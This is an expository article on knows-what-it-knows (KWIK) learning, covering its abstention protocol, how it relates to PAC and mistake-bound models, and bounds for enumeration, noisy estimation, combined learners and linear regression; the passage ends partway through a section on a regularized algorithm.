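# Knows-what-it-knows learning and finite bounds on how often a learner abstains

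## The learning protocol and what a finite bound on abstentions means

Knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning is a framework in computational learning theory. A KWIK learner receives inputs one at a time and must either give an accurate answer to each or reply "I don't know". Researchers call this reply an abstention and write it as ⊥. After an abstention, the learner sees the correct answer or a noisy sample of it. The total number of abstentions must stay within a fixed limit, the KWIK bound, no matter which inputs arrive or how long the run lasts.

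*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the framework. It grew out of reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting in an environment and observing what follows. Some exploration algorithms in that field, such as Rmax, already separated what they had estimated accurately from what they had not. Li and colleagues made this distinction a requirement on prediction itself, independent of reinforcement learning. They expected it to be useful elsewhere too, for instance in detecting anomalies or wherever a wrong prediction has serious consequences. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, a survey by Balsubramani (2015), gives the example of a general practitioner who sees a patient with ambiguous symptoms. Referring the patient to a specialist takes time and money, but a wrong diagnosis can be far worse.

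### The protocol

A KWIK problem starts with a hypothesis class H, a set of candidate rules that each assign an output to every input. The learner tries to identify which rule in H is the true one. A run goes as follows.

1. The learner and the environment both know H and two numbers, ε and δ.
2. The environment picks one rule h* from H as the target and keeps it hidden.
3. The environment picks an input x and shows it to the learner.
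4. The learner outputs either an answer ŷ or ⊥.
5. If the learner answers, ŷ must lie within ε of the true value y = h*(x). A single answer outside that margin makes the whole run a failure. The learner gets no feedback on its answer.
6. If the learner abstains, it sees y, or a noisy observation of y. The run returns to step 3.

The environment chooses both the target and the inputs adversarially, so a KWIK guarantee must hold for the worst target and the worst sequence of inputs. The adversary is also adaptive, meaning it may choose each input after seeing the learner's earlier replies, whereas an oblivious adversary fixes the sequence in advance. This setting comes from the exploration problem, where a program's own actions determine which inputs it receives next, so no fixed probability distribution describes them. A guarantee that holds for every sequence covers such a program without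 requiring a model of how its inputs depend on its actions.

In Balsubramani's version of the definition, two requirements must both hold over an entire run with probability at least 1 − δ. First, every answer must lie within ε of the truth. Second, the number of ⊥ replies must stay below a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and some measure of the size of H. Li and colleagues write this limit as B(ε, δ) and treat polynomial growth as the ideal. A learner could trivially meet the first requirement alone by always abstaining, or the second alone by always guessing.

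The accuracy ε matters when outputs are numbers. If the true value is a probability of 0.30 and ε is 0.05, any answer from 0.25 to 0.35 passes. An answer to a yes/no question is either right or wrong. The failure probability δ is needed mainly because of noise. A learner that estimates how often a coin lands heads by watching tosses can always see an unlucky series. δ applies to the whole run. With δ = 0.01, at most one run in a hundred breaks the rules at any point, even if each run contains a million answers. This guarantee is much stronger than being right 99% of the time, which would allow 10,000 errors in each of those runs.

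Step 2 relies on the assumption that the true rule is in H. A problem is called realizable if this assumption holds and agnostic if it doesn't. A learner becomes certain by ruling out candidates, so if the true rule was never among them, the remaining candidates may agree with one another and all be wrong. Li and colleagues ask that the limit on abstentions hold even then, but concede that the answers need not be accurate. The learner may therefore use up its abstentions and go on to answer wrongly, and as long as it keeps answering, it receives no labels that could expose the error. Balsubramani remarks that an agnostic version has to relax the accuracy requirement.

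Memorization is the simplest learner that meets the definition. Suppose an office receives 300 kinds of request, and each kind goes to one particular desk. The learner keeps a table with a blank entry for each kind. When a request arrives and its entry is blank, the learner abstains, is shown the right desk and writes it down. If the entry is already filled, the learner answers from the table. Each kind of request causes at most one abstention, so the learner abstains at most 300 times. In general, the KWIK bound of memorization equals the number of possible inputs, provided that this number is finite and the labels are noise-free.

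Memorization doesn't use H. If H contains every possible assignment of requests to desks, using it wouldn't help anyway, because knowing the right desks for 299 kinds of request doesn't help predict the desk for the 300th. But the bound quickly becomes useless as inputs gain attributes. Twenty yes/no attributes already give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different inputs, so a memorizing learner could abstain on a million decisions in a row without exceeding its bound. Better bounds require structure in H, so that the answers to some inputs limit what the answers to others can be.

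### Two older models of learning

The KWIK definition borrows from two earlier models. Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) introduced what is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know, and the learner studies a batch of examples before it commits to a rule. The rule may be wrong on a small share ε of future inputs. With a small probability δ, the batch is so unrepresentative that the rule is wrong on more than that share. In KWIK learning, ε instead means the margin of error allowed on each answer.

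Learning from random inputs depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Take rules that answer "yes" inside some interval of the number line and "no" outside it. Two points can receive all four combinations of labels, but three cannot receive all eight, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The VC dimension is therefore 2. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, proved that a class is learnable from random examples, whatever their distribution, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Their formula for a sufficient sample size gives about 16,600 examples for intervals when ε and δ are both 0.01. The resulting rule may still be wrong on 1% of inputs, and the model does not require it to improve.

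The mistake-bound model drops both the random inputs and the training phase. In Littlestone's (1988) version, from *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, an adversary may choose and order the inputs, and the learner must answer each one before being told whether it was right. The learner is judged by its mistake bound, the largest number of wrong answers it can give over the whole run. Littlestone notes that this bound does not determine when the mistakes will occur, since an adversary may repeat a familiar input for as long as it likes before presenting a new one. Likewise, a KWIK bound does not determine when abstentions will occur.

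Littlestone also found the best possible mistake bound. An adversary can force a mistake by presenting an input on which the remaining candidates disagree, waiting for the learner's answer and declaring it wrong. It can continue as long as some rule in the class fits all the labels given so far. Its plan is a binary tree in which every node holds an input, the two branches stand for the two labels, and every path from top to bottom fits some rule in the class. The depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind, now called the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes an adversary can force, and Littlestone gave a learner that never makes more.

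The Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension and can be much larger. Threshold rules, which answer "yes" up to some cut-off and "no" beyond it, are an example. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (2026) includes a short proof that on N ordered points these rules have VC dimension 1 and Littlestone dimension log₂(N + 1), rounded down. For 1,023 points the Littlestone dimension is 10, because the adversary can halve the range of possible cut-offs ten times. If the cut-off may be any number between 0 and 1, the adversary can keep halving forever. Reviewing the standard results in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, Daga and Ramu (2026) note that the Littlestone dimension is then infinite while the VC dimension is still 1. So a class can be easy to learn from random inputs even though no learner can guarantee a finite number of mistakes when an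 adversary chooses the inputs.

| | PAC | Mistake bound | KWIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of inputs | Fixed random distribution | Adversary | Adversary |
| May the learner abstain? | No | No | Yes |
| When it sees labels | During training | After every answer | After every abstention |
| Quantity under control | Share of wrong answers | Number of wrong answers | Number of abstentions |

With exact labels, any KWIK learner can be turned into a mistake-bound learner with the same bound. The new learner runs the KWIK learner and repeats its answers. When the KWIK learner abstains, the new learner guesses, then gives it the correct label once that is revealed. The KWIK learner's answers are all correct, so only the guesses can be wrong, and their number is at most the KWIK bound. Li and colleagues add that a mistake-bound learner can be used to build a PAC learner for the same class, which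 makes KWIK learning the most demanding of the three models.

No learner can have a KWIK bound smaller than the Littlestone dimension, because if it guessed instead of abstaining, it would beat the best possible mistake bound. The KWIK bound for thresholds on 1,023 points is therefore at least 10, and a class with infinite Littlestone dimension has no finite KWIK bound. This lower limit can be very loose, because for some classes the KWIK bound is exponentially larger than the mistake bound. In 2008, Li and colleagues knew of no dimension that determines the best KWIK bound as the Littlestone dimension determines the best mistake bound, and they listed finding one as an open problem.

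### A count and a rate

Suppose a program passes every case on which it abstains to a human supervisor. If its KWIK bound is 300, the supervisor answers at most 300 questions, no matter how many decisions the program makes. A program that refers 1% of its cases sends the supervisor 10,000 questions in every million decisions. Over a short run, the second program may well ask fewer questions than the first, because 1% adds up to 300 only after 30,000 decisions. After that it asks more, and the difference keeps growing.

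The bound only limits the total number of questions. The 300th might come at decision 300, at decision 900,000 or never, so the supervisor has to stay available throughout the run. The bound also assumes that the target doesn't change during the run. If the office moves its desks around, the old guarantee no longer applies.

Some guarantees are weaker than a finite bound on the total number of requests but stronger than a constant rate. A learner with sublinear queries may keep asking indefinitely, but the number of its requests grows more slowly than the number of steps. If requests grow as the square root of the number of steps, the learner makes 1,000 requests in the first million steps and 10,000 in the first hundred million. The rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the supervisor must still keep answering requests.

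The best-known forerunner of KWIK learning bounds the rate at which a program abstains. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, kept Valiant's random inputs but asked for a program with three possible outputs: "Yes", "No" and "I don't know". They called a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces never misclassifies anything. Since a program that always outputs "I don't know" would qualify, they also required that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program abstain on at most a fraction ε of inputs. In their example, a program that has learned a tax rule about who counts as a dependant might be unable to classify an under-age great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, but it would output "I don't know" instead of guessing. The program keeps every candidate formula that fits the examples and answers only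 when they all agree. Learning stops once the program is finished, so with ε at 1% it may go on abstaining 10,000 times in every million cases.

### When the learner sees the label

A later paper, *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010), drops the rule that the learner sees a label only after abstaining. It allows the learner a limited number of mistakes and reveals the correct label after every round. Balsubramani observes that this change does not matter for a learner that makes no mistakes and sees exact labels, because such a learner has already worked out the label when it answers. A learner that can make mistakes needs the extra labels to find out when it has made one. When labels are noisy, the extra labels would also help the learner improve its estimates.

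Under the original rule, the number of abstentions is also the number of labels that somebody has to supply. If a label follows every round, a million decisions take a million labels, and a bound of 300 abstentions no longer measures the supervisor's work. Labeling every round suits a setting where the truth comes out anyway, as tomorrow's weather does. The main results of *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) and *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) also assume that the learner sees the label every round. Both papers also study a "censored" variant in which the learner sees a label only when it has made a prediction. This variant reverses the KWIK rule and fits systems in which an abstention triggers a cautious default and nobody investigates the case further.

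## Finite sets of hypotheses, learned by elimination

Memorization doesn't use the hypothesis class, so it may need a label for every possible input. If the class is finite and labels are exact, a learner can instead eliminate the hypotheses that a label contradicts. Li and colleagues call this the enumeration algorithm. It keeps the version space, the set of hypotheses that agree with every answer seen so far, which starts as the whole class H. For each input, if every hypothesis in the version space predicts the same answer, the learner gives that answer. If any two differ, it abstains, sees the correct answer and removes every hypothesis that predicted something else.

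The KWIK bound is |H| − 1, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. The learner abstains only when two remaining hypotheses disagree, and the label must contradict at least one of them, so every abstention removes at least one hypothesis. The true rule is never removed, so after |H| − 1 abstentions only the true rule can be left, and the learner never abstains again. Every answer the learner gives is correct, because the true rule is always among the hypotheses that agree on it.

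The learner has to abstain even when 99 hypotheses predict "yes" and one predicts "no", because an adversary chooses the target and the one predicting "no" may well be the true rule. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) cites a proof that the optimal strategy is to predict only if the whole version space agrees. On yes/no questions with exact labels, no learner that is always right can abstain less often than enumeration, because either answer might be wrong whenever two hypotheses disagree, and a label would eliminate nothing when they all agree.

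### The bar example

Li and colleagues illustrate enumeration with a bar that has n regular patrons. One is an instigator, who starts a fight whenever he comes unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. Each evening the learner sees who has come and must predict whether a fight will break out, without knowing who has which role. There are n(n − 1) ways to assign the two roles, so the KWIK bound for enumeration is n(n − 1) − 1. A learner that memorizes outcomes may need a label for each of the 2ⁿ possible groups. With 30 patrons, enumeration abstains at most 869 times, while the bound for memorization is over a billion.

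Suppose there are four patrons, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, which gives 12 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. Ben is the instigator and Dan the peacemaker.

| Night | In the bar | Remaining pairs that predict a fight | Learner's reply | What happens | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four | 0 of 12 | No fight | No fight | 12 |
| 2 | Ana, Ben | 4 of 12 | ⊥ | Fight | 4 |
| 3 | Ana, Cleo | 1 of 4 | ⊥ | No fight | 3 |
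| 4 | Cleo, Dan | 0 of 3 | No fight | No fight | 3 |
| 5 | Ben, Cleo | 1 of 3 | ⊥ | Fight | 1 |

The learner abstains three times and can then predict every evening. On nights 1 and 4 it answers correctly without knowing who the instigator is. On nights 2 and 5 most of the remaining pairs predict a quiet evening, so a learner that followed the majority would have been wrong both times.

An adversary can prolong the learning by arranging quiet evenings that each eliminate few pairs, but it can't reach the bound of 11 here because the first abstention always eliminates at least three of the 12 pairs. No sequence of evenings forces more than eight abstentions. For some other classes, such as rules that answer "yes" to a single input, an adversary can force all |H| − 1 abstentions.

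Elimination can also work when H is infinite, if each label rules out enough hypotheses. In another example from Li and colleagues, the target is the distance to an unknown point in the plane. The first label places the point on a circle around the first input. The second label gives another circle, and the two circles usually cross at two candidate points. The learner can then answer for any input on the line through the first two inputs, because every point on that line is equally far from both candidates. The learner abstains a third time at the first input off the line, and that label leaves only one candidate. The KWIK bound is therefore 3 in the plane, and d + 1 in d dimensions.

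### Coins and dice

This procedure fails when observations are noisy, because a single observation may not contradict any hypothesis. For example, a learner might have to state the probability p that a biased coin lands heads, seeing one toss each time it abstains. Heads is possible for every p above zero, so one toss eliminates almost no candidates, and the learner has to average many tosses instead.

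Hoeffding's inequality gives the number it needs. After T independent tosses, let p̂ be the share that came up heads. The probability that p̂ misses p by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Tε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives the KWIK bound:

T = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ)

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 184.4, so the learner abstains 185 times and then answers p̂ for the rest of the run. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the number to 738, because T is proportional to 1/ε². Reducing δ tenfold to 0.005, with ε still at 0.1, raises it only to 300. The length of the run doesn't affect these numbers, because the learner fixes its estimate once. If the 185 tosses are unrepresentative, all its later answers are wrong.

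A learner can treat an n-sided die as n coins, each recording whether a particular side came up. Balsubramani gives a KWIK bound of O((n/ε²) ln(n/δ)) for this problem, where O(·) leaves out constant factors. If ε only limits the error on each side separately, fewer rolls are enough, because every roll is an observation of all n coins. Allowing each coin a failure probability of δ/n gives a bound of (1/(2ε²)) ln(2n/δ) rolls, or 275 for a six-sided die at the same ε and δ. Exploration algorithms use the same method to estimate where an action will lead.

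### Combining learners

Larger problems often break into parts that a learner can already handle. Li and colleagues give rules for combining k learners so that the KWIK bound of the combined learner follows from the individual bounds B₁, …, B_k.

| Rule | When it applies | KWIK bound |
|---|---|---|
| Input partition | Each learner covers a separate set of inputs | Σ Bᵢ(ε, δ/k) |
| Output combination | All learners see the same input, and each predicts one part of the output | Σ Bᵢ(ε, δ/k) |
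| Cross product | Inputs and outputs are both lists, with one learner for each position | Σ Bᵢ(ε, δ/k) |
| Union | The target is in one of k classes, and labels are exact | (k − 1) + Σ Bᵢ(ε, δ) |
| Noisy union | The target is in one of k classes, and labels are noisy | O((k/ε²) ln(k/δ)) + Σ Bᵢ(ε/4, δ/(k + 1)) |

Input partition passes each input to the learner responsible for it. For example, ten machines, each with its own unknown failure rate, need ten coin learners. The probability that at least one learner fails is at most the sum of the learners' failure probabilities, so limiting each to δ/10 keeps the overall probability within δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each learner abstains 300 times instead of 185, for a total of 3,000. Memorization is also an input partition, with one learner per input and one abstention per learner.

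Output combination and cross product run several learners at once and abstain if any of them abstains. In both, ε is the margin of error for each part of the output. Every abstention comes from at least one learner, so the total can't exceed the sum of their bounds. The total may be much smaller, since one observation, such as a die roll, can inform several learners.

The union rule applies when there are k hypothesis classes and the learner doesn't know which one contains the target. It runs a separate learner for each class. If any of them abstains, the combined learner abstains and passes the label to those that abstained. If they all answer but disagree, it abstains and drops every learner that the label contradicts. There can be at most k − 1 such disagreements, since each removes at least one learner and the one for the correct class always stays. Enumeration is the special case in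 which every class contains a single hypothesis and so has a KWIK bound of zero.

Li and colleagues work through an example with two classes of functions on the number line. One contains the distances from an unknown point, |x − c|, and the other the straight lines. Each class has a KWIK bound of 2. The target function is |x − 4|.

1. The input is 2. Neither learner can answer, so the combined learner abstains and sees the label 2.
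2. The input is 8. It abstains again and sees the label 4. The only point at distance 2 from 2 and distance 4 from 8 is c = 4. The only line through both observations is y = x/3 + 4/3.
3. The input is 1. The distance learner answers 3, and the line learner answers 5/3. The combined learner abstains, sees the label 3 and drops the line learner.

From then on, it answers every input correctly. It has abstained three times, fewer than the bound of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, because both learners used the same two labels.

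The line learner followed its rules and was still wrong at the third step, because its class didn't contain the target. The distance learner exposed the error. In an agnostic problem, the target may not be in any class on the list. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) studied a version of the framework that allows for this and found that learning can then be much slower.

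### Choosing between forecasters

The union rule drops a learner after one wrong answer, which is unsafe when labels are noisy. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 80% and another at 30%, and the true chance is 80%. One day in five is dry, and on those days the 30% forecast looks better, so dropping a forecaster after one miss would remove the correct one.

Noisy union therefore compares squared errors over many disagreements. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) averages p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the same for every forecaster, and the second is zero only for a correct one. In the example, the averages are 0.16 and 0.41. The correct forecaster may have the larger error on a single day, but over 100 such days the expected totals are 16 and 41. Days on which the forecasters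 nearly agree don't count, because the learner answers on those days and so receives no label.

For two classes, Li and colleagues run each learner at accuracy ε/4. If the two predictions are within ε of each other, the combined learner answers with their midpoint. One of the predictions is within ε/4 of the truth and at most ε/2 from the midpoint, so the answer is off by at most 3ε/4. If the predictions are further apart, the combined learner abstains and adds each learner's squared error to a running total. By Hoeffding's inequality, (8/ε²) ln(3/δ) disagreements are enough to identify the better learner with failure probability δ/3. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 3,276 abstentions, compared with one when labels are exact. This bound is for the hardest case, in which the predictions are barely more than ε apart. If they always differed by 0.5, the same inequality would give 132.

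Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009) extended the method to k forecasters in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*. They describe a newcomer to a town with k radio and TV stations who wants to know which weather forecaster to trust. Comparing the forecasters' errors avoids having to count how often it rains under identical conditions. An adversary could keep changing the conditions, so the number of observations needed for counting would grow with the number of possible inputs. In the adaptive version of the problem, each forecaster is itself a KWIK learner that has to be trained.

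Their algorithm answers when all remaining forecasts lie within ε of one another. Otherwise it abstains and updates the comparison between each pair of forecasters whose forecasts differ by at least ε/2. Once a comparison includes m disagreements, where m is of order (1/ε²) ln(k/δ), the algorithm drops the forecaster with the larger total error. The number of abstentions grows in proportion to k, the number of forecasters, apart from a logarithmic factor, even though there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. At every abstention the highest and lowest forecasts are more than ε apart, so the correct forecast is at least ε/2 from one of them. Each abstention therefore advances at least one of the k − 1 comparisons that involve the correct forecaster. Diuk and colleagues proved an upper bound of order (k/ε²) ln(k/δ), plus the abstentions of the individual learners. They also proved a lower bound of the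 same order for any algorithm, by constructing inputs that make the learner eliminate the k − 1 wrong forecasters one at a time.

They tested the algorithm inside reinforcement-learning programs that had to learn which variables affected which. Each "meteorologist" was a guess about the relevant variables. One test simulated stock trading. In another, a system administrator looked after eight machines connected in a ring, where a machine was more likely to fail if its neighbors were down. In both tests, the new program learned to act well much faster than an older one whose bound grows with k². In stock trading, it did about as well as a program that was given the relevant variables from the start.

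Diuk and colleagues also ran a LEGO robot on a surface where the effect of each command depended on the area the robot was in. The robot had four candidate maps of these areas, only one of them correct. It settled on the correct map and came to perform as well as a robot that had been given that map. A robot that used a wrong map failed to learn a way to the goal.

These experiments measured reward, not abstentions. For the two simulations, Diuk and colleagues chose m by trying different values instead of calculating it from ε and δ. They used m = 7 for stock trading and m = 50 for the machines. Even without its constant factor, the formula gives several hundred at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The results support the method as a fast way to choose between models, but they don't test the guarantee that its answers are accurate.

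### Models weighted by a prior

A Bayesian predictor reweights models rather than dropping them after a fixed number of comparisons. Each model starts with a weight, its prior, which rises or falls according to how probable the model made the observations so far. The prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, turned such a predictor into a KWIK learner that sees a sequence of symbols and must state the probabilities for the next one.

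An older result bounds the predictor's expected total error over an infinite sequence by ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true model. The error here is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With 1,000 equally weighted models, the bound is about 6.9. But calculating the error at a given step requires knowing the true model, so the learner can't use this bound to decide when to abstain.

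Lattimore and colleagues therefore constructed an upper estimate of the error that depends only on what the learner has seen. They take all models that the observations have not made implausible and find the greatest distance between any of them and the average prediction, adjusted for prior weights. The learner answers if this estimate is at most ε and abstains otherwise. With K equally weighted models, the estimates sum over the whole run to at most a constant times K ln(K/δ), with high probability. Each abstention adds more than ε to that total, so there can be only O((K/ε) ln(K/δ)) of them. If ε₁ instead limits the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability given to any event, the bound becomes O((K/ε₁²) ln(K/δ)), which matches the bound for k forecasters.

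The Bayesian learner may do better in practice because it reduces a poor model's weight gradually instead of waiting for m disagreements. Its computing time per step also grows with K, whereas that of a simple version of the forecaster algorithm grows with K². Lattimore and colleagues tested their estimate on 20,000 simulated sequences of 100 fair coin tosses, with 41 possible coins as models. The estimate was close to what Hoeffding's inequality gives for a coin at a single step, so they suspected that the general bound is too loose for such simple cases.

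Their setting differs from the original protocol in two ways. The environment chooses a model once, and that model generates the whole sequence, so no adversary picks a new input at each step. The learner also sees the next symbol whether or not it abstains.

The KWIK result covers only finite sets of models. A prior can also spread its weight over a countably infinite set, one whose members can be listed as first, second, third and so on. The estimates still have a finite total if the prior has finite entropy, meaning roughly that it isn't spread too thinly. However, calculating them requires the prior weight of the true model. With K equally weighted models this weight is 1/K, but the models in an infinite set can't all have the same weight. Lattimore and colleagues suggest assuming some small weight w, with a penalty of order (1/w) ln(1/w). The guarantee then holds only if the true model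 has a weight of at least w. At most 1/w models can, so the guarantee again covers a finite set. They also suggest lowering the assumed weight over time, but leave the analysis to future work.

For some countably infinite sets of models, no method can guarantee a finite bound on abstentions. Suppose model number k produces k ones followed by zeros forever. As long as only ones have appeared, the next symbol could be either, so a learner that must not be wrong has to abstain every time. It abstains on all k ones and on the first zero, which identifies the model, for a total of k + 1 abstentions. That number is finite for every model, but k can be arbitrarily large, so no bound fixed in advance holds for the whole set.

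## Linear functions, with exact and noisy labels

Enumeration is guaranteed to remove at least one hypothesis per label, which gives no finite bound for an infinite class. Linear functions form an infinite class, but every useful label rules out a large part of the remaining functions. A linear function multiplies each number in the input by a fixed weight and adds the products, so a learner that has found the weights can answer for any input. With n weights and exact labels, the KWIK bound is n. Noise raises this bound considerably, by an amount that depends partly on whether the adversary can react to earlier labels.

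### A route with hidden costs

Li and colleagues introduce the linear case with a program that makes repeated trips across a small map, where three paths lead from the start to the goal. Each edge has three features, each 0 or 1, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The program is given the map and the features but not the weights, which are [1, 2, 0]. It observes the cost of every edge it crosses.

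| Path | Features of its edges | True cost | Cost if the weights were [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Four [1, 1, 1], two [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | Four [1, 1, 1], one [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | Four [1, 1, 1], one [0, 1, 1], one [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

The middle path has the fewest edges, so the program tries it first. It learns that a [1, 1, 1] edge costs 3 and a [1, 0, 0] edge costs 1. The first weight must therefore be 1, and the other two must add up to 2, which leaves infinitely many possibilities. A least-squares method, which minimizes squared error on past data, must pick one of them, and [1, 1, 1] is a natural choice. With those weights the middle path looks like the one with the lowest cost, so the program keeps taking it, never crosses a new kind of edge and never learns that the top path costs less.

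A KWIK learner instead works out which costs the data already determine. The features [0, 1, 1] equal [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so that edge must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. An edge with features [0, 0, 0] costs nothing. The bottom path therefore costs 14, and the program can rule it out without taking it. But no combination of [1, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 0] gives [0, 0, 1], so the cost of that edge is still unknown. The program provisionally sets it to zero, which makes the top path worth trying, and on the second trip it finds that the cost is zero. It can now solve for all three weights, and it takes the top path from then on.

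The program took a suboptimal path only once. In general, Li and colleagues show that such a program takes a suboptimal path at most as many times as there are weights, because every trip either is optimal or reveals a cost that the program couldn't have calculated.

### Why n abstentions are enough

The same reasoning proves the KWIK bound. Let x₁, …, x_k be the inputs on which the learner has abstained so far, and let y₁, …, y_k be their exact labels. A new input x falls into one of two cases.

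- x is a weighted sum of the earlier inputs, x = a₁x₁ + … + a_k x_k. Every weight vector w that fits the labels then gives w·x = a₁y₁ + … + a_k y_k, so the learner answers with that number.
- x is linearly independent of the earlier inputs, meaning that no such sum exists. Some direction v is then perpendicular to all the earlier inputs but not to x. Adding a multiple of v to w changes none of the earlier labels, yet it can give w·x any value at all. The learner has to abstain.

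Each abstention adds an input that is linearly independent of the earlier ones. An n-dimensional space contains at most n linearly independent vectors, so the learner abstains at most n times. An adversary can force all n abstentions by presenting inputs that each have a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, so no accurate learner has a smaller bound.

The learner still answers only when all hypotheses in the version space give the same answer. It can check this by solving a system of linear equations, without listing the version space. For an input with 20 yes/no attributes, the bound on abstentions is 20 if the target is linear in those attributes, compared with over a million for memorization.

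The argument also covers functions that become linear after a change of variables. A straight line mx + b is linear in the pair (x, 1), so its bound is 2. The distance from an unknown point c needs one more step. If y is the distance from x to c, then

y² = ‖x‖² − 2c·x + ‖c‖²

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The learner knows x, so it can subtract ‖x‖² from the squared label. What remains is linear in x with an added constant, and it has n + 1 unknown weights: the n entries of −2c, and ‖c‖². The KWIK bound is therefore n + 1, the number that intersecting circles gave for the plane. This learner treats ‖c‖² as a separate unknown, although c determines it, so it can miss a shortcut. A label of 0 on the first input reveals c immediately, but the linear learner would still abstain on the next new input.

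In 2008, Li and colleagues knew of no bound for learning distances from noisy labels. Squaring is one obstacle, because the square of a noisy distance is on average larger than the square of the true one. They also asked whether there is a general way to turn a learner that needs exact labels into one that tolerates noise.

### Measuring uncertainty when labels are noisy

With noisy labels, a learner's prediction for x may be inaccurate even when x is a linear combination of earlier inputs. If the earlier inputs are [1, 0] and [1, 0.001], the new input [0, 1] is 1,000 times their difference, so exact labels determine its value. But if each label may be off by 0.01, the calculated value may be off by 20.

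In *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Strehl and Littman gave an algorithm that takes this into account. They assume that the inputs and the true weight vector θ have length at most 1, and that the label for each input x lies between −1 and 1 and has mean θ·x. The adversary is adaptive. The algorithm stores only the inputs on which it abstained, as the rows of a matrix X.

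The algorithm then examines n perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of XᵀX. Each direction's eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the stored inputs along that direction, so it measures how much data the learner has there. The algorithm treats directions with an eigenvalue of at least 1 as observed and the rest as barely seen. For a new input x, it computes two quantities.

- **Support from past data, ‖q̄‖.** The part of x in the observed directions is a weighted sum of stored inputs, and q̄ is the list of weights in that sum. If Ū holds the observed directions and Λ̄ their eigenvalues, q̄ = XŪΛ̄⁻¹Ūᵀx. A short q̄ means that the estimate averages over many labels, so their noise largely cancels.
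- **The unfamiliar part, ‖v̄‖.** This is the length of the part of x that lies in barely seen directions.

For example, suppose the learner has stored [1, 0] a hundred times and nothing else. For the input [1, 0], q̄ has 100 entries of 0.01, so its length is 0.1, and v̄ is zero. For the input [0.6, 0.8], q̄ is shorter, but v̄ has length 0.8 because the data contain no information about the second weight.

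The algorithm answers if ‖q̄‖ ≤ α₁ and ‖v̄‖ ≤ α₂, where α₁ and α₂ are thresholds set in advance. Its answer is θ̂·x, where θ̂ is the vector of length at most 1 that best fits the stored labels. If either norm exceeds its threshold, the algorithm abstains and stores the new input with its label.

Two lemmas show that the answers are accurate. One relates the error on x to the errors on the stored inputs:

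|(θ − θ̂)·x| ≤ ‖q̄‖ Δ + 2‖v̄‖

Here Δ² is the sum of the squared differences between the predictions of θ̂ and θ on all stored inputs. The part of x in observed directions is a combination of stored inputs, so its error is at most ‖q̄‖ Δ. On the remaining part, θ and θ̂ may be completely different, but both have length at most 1, so this part adds at most 2‖v̄‖ to the error.

The other lemma is that if Δ² is large enough, θ̂ almost certainly fits the noisy labels worse than θ does. Δ² must be at least of order √m, where m is the number of stored labels, because random noise can make θ̂ appear to fit better by about that much.

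Suppose the algorithm gives an answer off by more than ε. With α₂ = ε/4, the unfamiliar part contributes at most ε/2 to the error, so Δ must be larger than ε/(2α₁). If α₁ is small enough, Δ² is then so large that θ would have fitted the labels better than θ̂, which contradicts the choice of θ̂ as the best fit. The lemma on fit applies to one fixed θ̂, but the algorithm may choose any of infinitely many. Strehl and Littman therefore apply the lemma to every point of a fine grid and use the point closest to θ̂.

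The number of grid points grows exponentially with n, so α₁ has to be of order ε²/n to keep the total failure probability below δ. Leaving out logarithms, a result on how fast the stored data fill the space limits the number of abstentions to order n/α₁² + n/α₂². The α₁ term dominates and gives a KWIK bound of order n³/ε⁴. Doubling the number of weights multiplies this bound by 8, and halving ε multiplies it by 16. For n = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10 million before constants and logarithms, compared with 10 abstentions when labels are exact.

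The bound is finite but probably far from tight. With a single weight and an input that is always 1, the learner only has to estimate an average, as with the biased coin. On the order of 1/ε² labels are enough for that, while the general formula gives 1/ε⁴.

### A simpler algorithm and the limits of its proof

*Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2009) simplified the algorithm by regularization. The new version adds n artificial observations, one for each weight, all with label 0, which pull the estimate toward zero. The pull is negligible where real data are plentiful, so its strength shows how far to trust the estimate. The algorithm abstains when ‖Qx‖ is at least a threshold α₀, where Q is the inverse of I + XᵀX and I is the identity matrix.

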